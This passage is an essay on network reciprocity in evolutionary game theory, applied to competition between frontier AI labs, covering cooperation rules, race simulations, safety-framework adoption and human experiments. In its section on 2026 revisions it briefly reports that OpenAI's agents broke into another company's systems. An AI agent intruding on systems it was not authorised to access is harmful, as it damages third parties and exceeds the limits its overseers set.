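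*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) gives an example in which four cooperators form a square block, surrounded by defectors, on a grid where everyone has four neighbours. With *c* set to 1, each cooperator receives *b* from two neighbours and loses 1 for each of the four it helps, so it earns 2*b* − 4. Each defector on the border touches one cooperator and earns *b*. If *b* is 5, the cooperators earn 6 and the border defectors 5, so the defectors copy them and the block grows. If *b* is 3, the cooperators earn 2 and the defectors 3, and the block disappears.

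A defector that copies the cooperators makes itself worse off. If *b* is 5 and one border defector switches alone, its payoff falls from 5 to 1, because it now gives up payoff to help four neighbours and still receives help from only one. The cooperator it copied was doing well because of its position inside the block, which the defector doesn't gain by switching.

### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found how large the benefit has to be when every player has the same number of neighbours, *k*. They used death-birth updating, in which a random player gives up its place at each step and its neighbours compete to fill it with their own strategy. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. The 2010 review *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes this as social learning,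 in which a random player reconsiders its strategy and tends to copy a successful neighbour.

Imagine one cooperator in a random place among *N* − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence on copying, its strategy would eventually take over the whole population with probability 1/*N*. Selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise that probability, and Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that they do when

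*b*/*c* > *k*.

The reason is easiest to see when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same open place. The cooperator gives up *c* for each of its *k* neighbours, or *kc* in total. Copying tends to put players of the same type next to each other, so the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. That extra neighbour is worth *b*, so the cooperator has the advantage if *b* is more than *kc*. Having more neighbours makes cooperation harder because the cooperator gives up another *c* for each one, while clustering still gives it only one extra *b*.

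The rule assumes that the population is much larger than *k* and that the network has no short loops, so a player's neighbours are not one another's neighbours. It also assumes weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly affects who copies whom. Five labs that all compete with one another violate the first two assumptions, and the size of the prize in an AI race makes the third doubtful.

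### Why the update rule matters

Ohtsuki and colleagues also tried birth-death updating, which reverses the order of events. The model first picks a player from the whole population, favouring those with higher payoffs, and that player's strategy then replaces a random neighbour's. Selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however large the benefit.

Under birth-death updating, a competing cooperator and defector are neighbours, since either may replace the other. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, which is worth *b*, but the defector receives *b* from the cooperator itself. These benefits cancel, leaving the cooperator behind by the full cost of cooperating. Under death-birth updating, the two competitors are usually two links apart, so the cooperator's help goes to other players rather than to its competitor.

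A third rule lets a player keep its own strategy if it compares well with its neighbours'. The threshold then rises to *k* + 2, because defectors at the border of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there and so are less likely to switch.

Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) found the contrast between birth-death and death-birth updating troubling, since no natural population follows a strict order of one birth and then one death. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, they proposed a mixture of the two. The order matters less than the step at which payoffs count. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019), when every player in a network has the same total strength of links, birth-death updating gives the same condition for cooperation as death-birth updating if payoffs affect which neighbour dies instead of who reproduces.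 Structure helps cooperation when payoffs decide a local contest between neighbours, but not when they decide who succeeds in the population as a whole. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) shows, for a wider family of imitation rules, that a single number captures a rule's whole effect on the condition for cooperation on a given network.

AI companies could fit either death-birth or birth-death updating. A lab resembles a player under death-birth updating if it reviews its safety policy and borrows from whichever rival is doing best. It is closer to birth-death updating if it grows through its overall success and takes a rival's customers and staff. In that case, no pattern of links would help careful labs.

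### Networks as small as the frontier

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, removed the need for a large population and equal numbers of neighbours. Their formula gives the critical ratio, the value that *b*/*c* has to exceed, for any network under death-birth updating and weak selection:

(*b*/*c*)* = *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁).

A random walk starts at a player and moves to a random neighbour at each step, possibly returning to the start. *t*₂ is the average time that the players at the two ends of a two-step walk have different strategies before one strategy takes over, and *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the same for one and three steps. Allen and colleagues calculate these times by tracing each player's strategy back through the neighbours it was copied from until the two lines of copying meet.

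A cooperator competes with players two links away, so *t*₂ measures how much longer it bears the cost than they do. Its helpers are one link away and its competitors' helpers are three links away, so *t*₃ − *t*₁ measures how much longer it receives the benefit than they do. Cooperation succeeds if the extra benefit outweighs the extra cost.

For example, in a ring of six players, two players who are one, two or three places apart have different strategies for an average of 5, 8 or 9 steps respectively. One move always ends one place away, so *t*₁ is 5. Two moves end back at the start half the time and two places away otherwise, so *t*₂ is 4. Three moves end one place away three quarters of the time and three places away otherwise, so *t*₃ is 6. The critical ratio is 4/(6 − 5) = 4, twice what the rule for large populations gives.

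When all *N* players have *k* neighbours, the formula simplifies to

(*b*/*c*)* = (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2),

which Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) also give, in a rearranged form, in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*. The result is positive only if each player is linked to fewer than half as many others as there are players in total.

| Network | Players | Neighbours each | Critical ratio |
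|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 4 | 2 | Infinite |
| Ring | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Ring | 100 | 2 | 2.04 |
| Everyone linked | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| Everyone linked | 6 | 5 | −5 |

If everyone is linked, the critical ratio is −(*N* − 1), and selection never favours cooperation. A player's strategy spreads when that player does better than the others, and helping all the others equally worsens the helper's relative position. The negative ratio means selection can favour spite instead. In a group of five, harming the others spreads if each of them loses more than the player who inflicts the harm. Labs that judge themselves only by their lead over rivals would have the same incentive to harm them.

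Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for every connected network of up to seven players with links of equal strength.

| Players | Possible networks | Networks that can favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 |

Among 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 players, 71% could favour cooperation. Cooperation is harder to sustain in small groups, but still possible if they have few links. However, nearly all the frontier labs compete with one another, and a network in which every player is linked to every other cannot favour cooperation at any size.

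Even where selection favours cooperation, the effect can be tiny. Suppose *b*/*c* is 5 on the ring of six and payoffs have a weight of 1% in determining a player's chance of being copied. Allen and colleagues' formula then gives a single cooperator's strategy a 16.75% chance of taking over, compared with 16.67% if payoffs had no effect.

The starting positions of cooperators also matter in small networks. Chen and colleagues derived a critical ratio for any starting arrangement when all players have the same number of neighbours. On the ring of six, the ratio is 4 for a single cooperator. It falls to 3.5 for two adjacent cooperators and 3.2 for three in a row, but rises to 6 for two on opposite sides, because they don't help each other and have only defectors as neighbours. A second careful lab can thus make conditions worse for cooperation if it has no dealings with the first.

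### Stars, pairs and blocs

A star, in which one hub is linked to several players who have no other links, can't support cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. When an outer player gives up its place, the hub always fills it because the hub is its only neighbour, so payoffs make no difference. Payoffs matter only when the hub gives up its place and the outer players compete for it. All of them received the same help from the hub, so the defectors' payoffs are higher than the cooperators' by the cost of helping.

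Joining two stars at their hubs changes this. Suppose everyone in one star cooperates and everyone in the other defects. If the defecting hub's place opens, the cooperating hub has earned well from its own outer players, and its competitors for the place are defectors who have earned nothing. If the cooperating hub's place opens, the high-earning cooperators around it have the advantage. The critical ratio is 5/2 when each hub has many outer players, about 3.3 with six players in total, and 4 with four. The four-player network is a line, the only network of that size that can favour cooperation.

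If many large stars are joined through their hubs, the *b*/*c* ratio needed for cooperation falls to 3/2, even though players have two neighbours on average. So when players have unequal numbers of links, cooperation can be favoured even if *b*/*c* is below *k*.

Strong pairs help most. Allen and colleagues consider players who are all linked to one another, but who each have one partner with whom they interact, and whom they copy, *w* times as much as anyone else. The critical ratio is then

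(*b*/*c*)* = (*w* − 2 + *N*)²/((*w* − 2)² − *N*).

With six players, cooperation becomes possible once *w* exceeds about 4.4. The ratio is 27 at *w* = 5, 3.4 at *w* = 10 and 1.8 at *w* = 20, and it approaches 1 as the tie gets stronger. Partners copy each other, so they usually have the same strategy, and most of a cooperator's help goes to someone who helps in return.

Larger blocs support cooperation less well than pairs. If six players form two groups of three with very weak links between the groups, the ratio is 4. It rises to 13 if the groups have four and two members, and to 16 for two groups of five. Dividing frontier labs into an American and a Chinese bloc would therefore do less for cooperation than close partnerships between individual labs.

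In all these cases the benefit goes to neighbours. Allen and colleagues also allow players to interact on one network and copy each other on another, and this reveals a problem for safety cooperation. If a lab's restraint lowers a danger that every other lab faces equally, defectors benefit as much as cooperators do. Cooperators then always earn less than defectors, and no pattern of copying can favour cooperation. Network reciprocity could support only safety cooperation whose benefits labs can largely keep among partners, such as privately shared safety findings or access to one another's evaluation tools. It could not support slowing down if the main benefit of doing so is a lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe.

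### Hubs in large networks

Real social networks often have a few hubs and many players with few links. Santos and Pacheco simulated such networks in *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* (2005). Their networks grow by preferential attachment, which means newcomers tend to link to players who already have many links. Cooperation became the dominant strategy across the entire range of payoffs they studied.

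A hub collects payoffs from many interactions, so its neighbours tend to copy it. If the hub defects, its neighbours start defecting too, and its payoff falls because it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. If it cooperates, its neighbours start to help it and its payoff grows. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) later studied several social dilemmas in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* and found that greater inequality in the number of links favoured cooperation in all of them.

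A hub alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, as the star network shows. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation declined when they weakened the correlations between players that arise as a network grows, such as the tendency of older hubs to be linked to one another. Their result held in communities as small as about 100 players, but there are far fewer frontier labs, and five or six players can't form a network with many hubs.

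Hubs also change the kind of problem the population faces. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) studied networks in which each pair of linked players faces a prisoner's dilemma. They found that cooperators and defectors coexist when players have similar numbers of links. When the numbers are very unequal, the population behaves as it would in a coordination game such as the stag hunt, and the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start.

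### When clustering hurts

Clustering helps much less when a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can shovel or wait. Suppose getting home is worth 4 points to each driver and the work of clearing the road takes away 2. If both shovel, they split the work and get 3 each. If only one does, the shoveller gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get nothing. Each driver therefore prefers to wait if the other shovels, and to shovel if the other waits. A safety measure has this structure if a lab would rather pay for it alone than go without it. Repairing a flaw in software that all the labs use might be an example.

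In a large mixed population with these payoffs, copying leads to two thirds of players shovelling, because at that share shovellers and waiters earn the same. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing the players on a grid often reduces cooperation below its level in a mixed population. A player surrounded by shovellers earns most by waiting, so the compact groups that help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma encourage defection here.

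This result also depends on how players revise their choices. Hauert and Doebeli's players picked a random neighbour and were more likely to copy it the more its payoff exceeded their own. Roca and colleagues describe a 2005 study that repeated the work with players who chose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves. In that study, cooperation was less common on the grid than in a mixed population when cooperating required little sacrifice, but more common when it required a large one.

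### Imitation and foresight

Network reciprocity depends on players who copy successful neighbours without checking whether the same choice would benefit them in their own position. A forward-looking player would check, and in the donation game would find that defection is the best reply on every network, because switching to cooperation immediately lowers the player's payoff by *kc* without changing the neighbours' current moves.

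Roca and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of players who choose the best reply to their neighbours' previous moves. Starting with half the players cooperating, they found almost the same outcome on grids, random networks and several kinds of network with hubs. The one important exception was the stag hunt on a grid. When they changed the initial share of cooperators, the grid could produce either more or less cooperation than a mixed population, depending on whether clusters could expand. In a stag hunt, a player inside a cooperative cluster has good reason to cooperate even without looking at anyone's payoff. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, a lab with four rivals does best to hold back if three of them hold back.

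Even when players imitate their neighbours, a network doesn't always promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Roca and colleagues found a significant effect on cooperation only when players always copied their best-scoring neighbour. Under Hauert and Doebeli's copying rule, the network mostly helped cooperation in the stag hunt. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) compared many ways of revising a strategy and found no network reciprocity under any that ignored neighbours' payoffs. Experiments suggest that people ignore their neighbours' payoffs when they revise their strategies.

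Labs watch their rivals' success, and one may adopt a rival's strategy because investors reward it. But weak selection poorly describes a race for a large prize. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) lists weak selection among the assumptions behind the exact results, along with simple models and the eventual takeover by one strategy. Allen and colleagues found their formula accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced a player's reproductive success by up to 2.5%. In the early race described above, racing past a SAFE rival nearly triples a lab's payoff if no disaster happens, and a difference of that size would dominate any decision about whom to copy.

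Dercole and colleagues asked when players who predict their own future payoffs would still cooperate. Players who looked only one round ahead always defected. Cooperation could take over any network if players looked several rounds ahead, cooperators temporarily stopped dealing with neighbours who exploited them, and *b*/*c* was high enough. The required ratio again tended to be higher in densely linked networks, but players responded to how their neighbours treated them and didn't need to know what those neighbours earned.

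## What network models of the AI race find

Most research on network reciprocity uses the donation game or similar dilemmas. Cimpeanu and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2022) instead put the race game on networks to test whether the pattern of links affects how many developers neglect safety. Networks with a few hubs greatly reduced UNSAFE play, but networks without hubs barely changed it.

### How the simulations work

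Each link is a separate two-player race with its own prize. Every player is either always SAFE or always UNSAFE, and its score is the total of its payoffs from all its races. At each step, a random player compares its score with that of a random neighbour. If the neighbour's score is higher by *d*, the player copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

A player copies a neighbour with probability one half when their scores are equal, over 99% when the neighbour is ahead by 5, and under 1% when the neighbour is behind by 5. Scores in the early race often differ by far more, so players almost always copy a higher-scoring neighbour.

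| Network | Players | Links per player |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked) | 100 | 99 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 |
| Scale-free, few triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |
| Scale-free, many triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |

Both scale-free networks have a few hubs. The first grows by preferential attachment. In the second, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the players at both ends, forming a triangle. Hubs form because well-connected players are at the ends of many links, so newcomers are more likely to connect to them. The triangles make this network more clustered than the first, meaning that a player's neighbours are more often linked to each other.

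With the early-race payoffs given earlier, when the probability of disaster is between about 0.33 and 0.78, developers have a higher payoff if they all choose SAFE than if they all choose UNSAFE, but copying in a complete network leads them to UNSAFE.

### Why a lattice barely helps

Results on the lattice were nearly the same as on the complete network. Players chose SAFE slightly more often near the top of the problem range, and giving each player eight neighbours instead of four made no important difference.

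The payoffs explain why clusters of SAFE players fail to grow. Suppose the disaster probability is 0.5 and a straight border separates SAFE players from UNSAFE ones. A SAFE player on the border has three SAFE neighbours and one UNSAFE neighbour, so it scores 3 × 51 + 1.8, or about 155. The UNSAFE player across the border has one SAFE neighbour and three UNSAFE ones, so it scores 75.6 + 3 × 38.3, or about 190. The SAFE player therefore copies the UNSAFE one. UNSAFE players still share a prize when they meet each other, whereas defectors in the donation game earn nothing from one another. The border moves the other way only when disaster is likely enough to bring UNSAFE scores down sufficiently. At a probability of 0.75, the UNSAFE player scores about 95.

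A lattice can have a larger effect in a different game. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, simulated players who can attack one another and give up some of their payoff to defend themselves. The players followed the same kind of copying rule and also had four neighbours. Defenders formed clusters that suppressed attacks, and secure behaviour dominated under a much wider range of conditions than in a mixed population.

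### Why hubs help

Both kinds of scale-free network reduced UNSAFE play in the early race, and the more clustered kind reduced it further. Suppose a hub has 50 links and the disaster probability is again 0.5. An UNSAFE hub surrounded by SAFE neighbours scores 3,780, but its score falls to about 1,900 once they copy it. A SAFE hub whose neighbours have copied it scores 2,550, so when the two hubs compare scores, the UNSAFE one switches to SAFE and its neighbours follow. A SAFE hub won't copy an ordinary UNSAFE player with four links, because that player scores at most about 300.

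The improvement was greatest at high disaster probabilities, around 0.65 to 0.78. Hubs did little to reduce UNSAFE play near the bottom of the problem range. *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, a short summary of the work by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, concludes that early races and races of unknown length still need governance.

In the late race, scale-free networks encouraged risk-taking where it would benefit the developers as a group. However, developers sometimes kept playing UNSAFE at disaster probabilities where SAFE would have been better for everyone.

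### Committed players at hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues then added committed players, who always play SAFE and never copy anyone, starting with the best-connected positions and working down.

In the early race, with a disaster probability of 0.5, UNSAFE play fell sharply as committed players filled the hubs. It fell a little more as they took the best-connected positions below the hubs, and then levelled off. Filling the same top 10% of positions in reverse order did not produce the same sharp drop, which suggests that the hubs were responsible. At a disaster probability of 0.1, where UNSAFE gives everyone a higher payoff, committed players reduced UNSAFE play more gradually.

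The effect was strongest in the late race. Placing one player committed to SAFE, 0.1% of the population, in the largest hub was usually enough to get everyone to play SAFE. Without that player, hubs in the late race tended to play UNSAFE whether or not that was best for the group.

The same committed player can also leave developers worse off. With a disaster probability of 0.1 and a 60% chance of exposure, two SAFE developers each earn about 1.0 per round in the late race, while two UNSAFE developers each earn about 1.16. Converting everyone to SAFE therefore lowers their payoffs by about 13%. This loss occurs only if a disaster hurts nobody but the developer that caused it.

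Committed players had very little effect on the other players in a complete network, even when they made up 10% of the population. Giving committed players extra resources also made little difference. In one test on a scale-free network, Cimpeanu and colleagues made 10% of the hubs committed and added 10 million to their scores, so that any neighbour comparing itself with one would copy it. UNSAFE play fell only slightly further than it did without the added resources. A neighbour that copies a committed hub can still copy an UNSAFE player later.

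### Dividing the score by the number of links

Hubs have an advantage because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's score by its number of links, scale-free networks behaved much like lattices. In part of the late race, they produced more harmful UNSAFE play than lattices or complete networks. In the example above, the same division lowers the SAFE hub's score from 2,550 to 51. An UNSAFE player whose neighbours are all SAFE now scores 75.6, so the hub copies it.

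Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from total scores to scores divided by each player's number of neighbours. In their game, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and exploiting a cooperator earns between 1 and 2. With total scores, cooperation dominated across that range. With fully divided scores, it almost disappeared once exploitation earned more than 1.2. Cooperators still held most hubs until the division was nearly complete, but those hubs changed strategy more often and so were worse at spreading cooperation.

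A cost for each link has a similar effect. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda charged players for every game they played. Once the charge reached about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation, hubs earned less than players with few links and began to copy them. When the charge equalled the reward, scale-free networks no longer had an advantage. Masuda attributes the hubs' success to their number of links rather than to how well they play.

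Divided scores fit frontier AI development better than total scores, because the labs all want the same prize and each additional rival makes a lab less likely to win it. Total scores make more sense for a company that sells AI products in fifty markets, since it can profit in all fifty. Dividing the scores removes most of the benefit of hubs.

### Fixed strategies and a single network

Players in these simulations cannot respond to what a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that earlier race models often omit such responses. They had pairs of people play a repeated race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose UNSAFE.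 The most reliable predictor of an UNSAFE choice was whether the opponent had chosen UNSAFE in the previous round. A lab that reacts this way might match a rival's restraint long before the rival's profits gave it a reason to copy, but it might also abandon its own restraint after one unsafe move by the rival.

The simulations also assume that players copy only the rivals they race against. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, separated these two kinds of link in the donation game. If each player interacts with *h* others, can copy *g* others, and has *l* neighbours who are in both groups, selection favours cooperation when

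*b*/*c* > *hg*/*l*.

With four neighbours of each kind, the benefit must be more than 4 times the cost if the two groups are identical, and more than 8 times if only half the neighbours overlap. If none overlap, no benefit is large enough. The rule assumes a large population and weak selection, and does not hold for every game. In public goods simulations, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* found that cooperation fell at first as players copied from further away, then recovered or stopped falling.

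The two networks differ for labs. Any company can read a lab's published safety policy, even if it doesn't compete with that lab. But even a lab's closest rivals often can't see its private safety work.

### A handful of labs or hundreds of firms

Fewer than ten labs work at the frontier, and nearly all of them compete with one another, so the complete network is the closest match. Results on this network are less favourable to safety with a handful of players than with 100. Under the same copying rule and early-race payoffs, a lone SAFE player is more likely to convert an UNSAFE population than a lone UNSAFE player is to convert a SAFE one only if the disaster probability exceeds about 0.77 with 100 players, 0.84 with five and 0.89 with three. No lab races against itself, so SAFE labs in a small mixed group face a noticeably larger share of UNSAFE opponents than UNSAFE labs do.

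The model fits the wider AI industry better. The Next Web's *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (2022), a popular account of this research, describes hundreds of separate AI races, some for marketing tools and others for military hardware. Many firms compete in one or two markets and a few large ones compete in dozens, which resembles a scale-free network. Ordinary sales also matter more to most of these firms than a single decisive prize, so their situation is closer to the late race, where one committed hub had the greatest effect.

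If that comparison is right, a large company that firmly maintained careful testing in all its markets could spread the practice to many smaller firms, which could reduce harm from carelessly built products. It would do little about dangers that arise while a frontier lab trains its next model, because the firms copying the practice do not train such models. A frontier lab can also use contracts to influence the firms that buy its models, without waiting for them to imitate it.

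### The spread of safety frameworks

The closest real example of imitation among labs is the spread of safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and later said it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies.

| Date | Companies with a published framework |
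|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 |
| May 2024, before the Seoul summit | 3 |
| March 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the second and third companies to act, are the best evidence of copying because they acted before the international pledge described below. But all three companies may have drawn on the same source, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that METR introduced the concept in 2023.

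A public pledge is a simpler explanation for the next nine frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR noted that August that only three of the sixteen had detailed policies before the pledge. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and the number had not risen by December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. Two more, IBM and Samsung, had published only related documents. The remaining twelve of the twenty signatories were the twelve companies with frameworks, so no company outside the pledge had published one. If rivals' success had been driving adoption, some of those companies would probably have published frameworks too, and adoption would probably have continued after March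 2025.

The pledge helps explain when companies published their frameworks, but many companies seem to have taken the contents from earlier ones. METR's comparison shows which parts spread most widely.

| Element | First three companies | Next nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 3 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 3 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 3 | 8 |
| Defined levels of dangerous capability | 3 | 6 |
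| Conditions for halting release | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |

All nine later companies promised safeguards and oversight, but only five said when they would stop developing a model. Halting development would set a lab back more in a race than any other form of restraint, so the pattern is consistent with companies readily copying commitments that hold them back little and being slower to copy those that hold them back more. This isn't proof, because some of the nine do not build the most capable models and may have had less need for such a rule. Companies that wrote such a rule also might not follow it.

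Since then, new laws have made the evidence harder to interpret, because a lab that publishes a framework now may simply be obeying them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and New York and the European Union have introduced related requirements. The laws may themselves be an indirect result of the first frameworks, since Anthropic says the principles in those frameworks helped to inform them.

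### Revisions up to 2026

Companies can copy a weakening of another company's safety policy as easily as a strengthening. When Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April and July.

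OpenAI's next major revision had a different cause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of cyberattack capability. New monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI also paused some frontier training. OpenAI changed course after its own agents broke into another company's systems, and the copying rule in these simulations does not allow a lab to learn from its own experience in this way.

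Anthropic's revisions also show how much a real lab differs from a committed player, which in the simulations stays SAFE and keeps all its links however little it earns. Anthropic never promised to do that, and *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the February change, notes that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If a lab stayed SAFE unconditionally and lost its investors or customers as a result, it would also lose the influence that made it a hub.

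## What people do in network experiments

Most of the network models above assume that players copy higher-earning neighbours. Researchers have tested this by putting people on artificial networks, and people mostly don't behave this way. In most of these experiments, a fixed network has made no difference to cooperation. Cooperation has been much higher when players can change their own connections.

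### How people revise their choices

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 biology students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. The players sat on a virtual four-by-four grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, each player made one choice that applied to all four neighbours. Two linked cooperators earned €0.30 each, and two linked defectors earned €0.10 each. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Players kept the same neighbours throughout in 15 groups and moved to new positions each round in the other ten.

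Cooperation began at about 70% in both treatments and then declined, with no significant difference between them. Stable clusters of cooperators never formed. To find out why, Traulsen and colleagues compared each choice with the one the player would have made by copying their best-scoring neighbour. At first, 62% of choices matched. The mismatched share shrank by about 4% per round, which would leave it at roughly 15% by the end.

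Players sometimes switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbours switched to defection 28% of the time, although there were only 45 such cases, and defectors with four defecting neighbours switched to cooperation 25% of the time. A cluster of cooperators can't last if more than a quarter of the players at its centre defect each round, and simulations with that much switching gave almost the same results whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

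Theorists treat such switches as random, but some players may have anticipated a higher payoff, since a cooperator among four cooperators earns €1.20 and would earn €1.60 by defecting. Players were also more likely to copy a neighbour the more that neighbour out-earned them, and this effect was strong enough that results derived for weak selection may not apply.

### Over a thousand players and a network with hubs

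*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. Of these, 625 played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with neighbours that changed every round.

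When players kept the same neighbours, cooperation started near 60% and settled around 30% on both networks, although simulations had suggested that hubs would be especially good at promoting it. When their neighbours changed, cooperation was low from the start, but they always played that part second, so their earlier experience may explain some of the difference.

Students' next choices depended on their own last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. Students who had just defected showed no such tendency and, if anything, defected more when their neighbours cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call people who behave this way moody conditional cooperators. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had already reported the pattern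 on a smaller lattice. Students could see their neighbours' earnings on the screen, but these earnings did not predict what students did next.

This would explain why the network had no effect. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) models a mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and finds the same level of cooperation on very different networks. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* reaches a similar result for a class of rules under which players judge their strategy without looking at others' payoffs.

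The experiment was a weaker test of hubs than its size suggests. The researchers showed students only earnings per link, to hide how many neighbours each player had, so a successful hub looked no richer than anyone else. In the simulations described earlier, dividing scores by the number of links also removed most of the benefit of hubs. People might still follow a hub that is visibly rich, such as a leading lab with conspicuous revenue.

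### Planted cooperators

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) ran a public goods game with 24 online players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total.

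One experiment compared five networks. They ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it, to a random network in which two people linked to the same person were rarely linked to each other. Average contributions fell in much the same way on all five, and the separate groups, which most resemble the frontier labs, did no better or worse than the rest.

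Suri and Watts then replaced four players with computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, placing them so that nearly every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People contributed more next to a full contributor and less next to a non-contributor. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike but not higher on average, because they reinforced low contributions as readily as high ones.

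In another 20 games, the four computer players, placed in two adjacent pairs, all contributed everything. People next to one computer player gave the most, people next to two gave less, and people next to none gave the least. Suri and Watts think too much generosity invites free riding. People two links from a computer player gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without computer players.

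These full contributors influenced only their direct neighbours, unlike the committed hub in the simulated late race. That limit matters little at the frontier, where nearly all the labs are direct rivals. The weaker response to a second committed player matters more, because it suggests that the remaining labs might take advantage if two rivals promised restraint unconditionally.

### When a fixed network helped

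Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed because the benefit of cooperating was too small relative to the number of neighbours. They placed players on a ring, where cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour, and set the benefit-to-cost ratio *b*/*c* above the number of neighbours *k*, as the theoretical rule requires.

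In the first experiment, 109 people from Yale's subject pool played 50 rounds with two neighbours each. A cooperator gave up 20 points and each neighbour received 60, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when the neighbours were fixed but declined when positions changed every round.

The second experiment had 1,163 online players, about 24 to a ring, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. It tested all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and kept falling in the others, including those where the two were equal. Changing everyone's position each round made cooperation decline even when the ratio was high enough.

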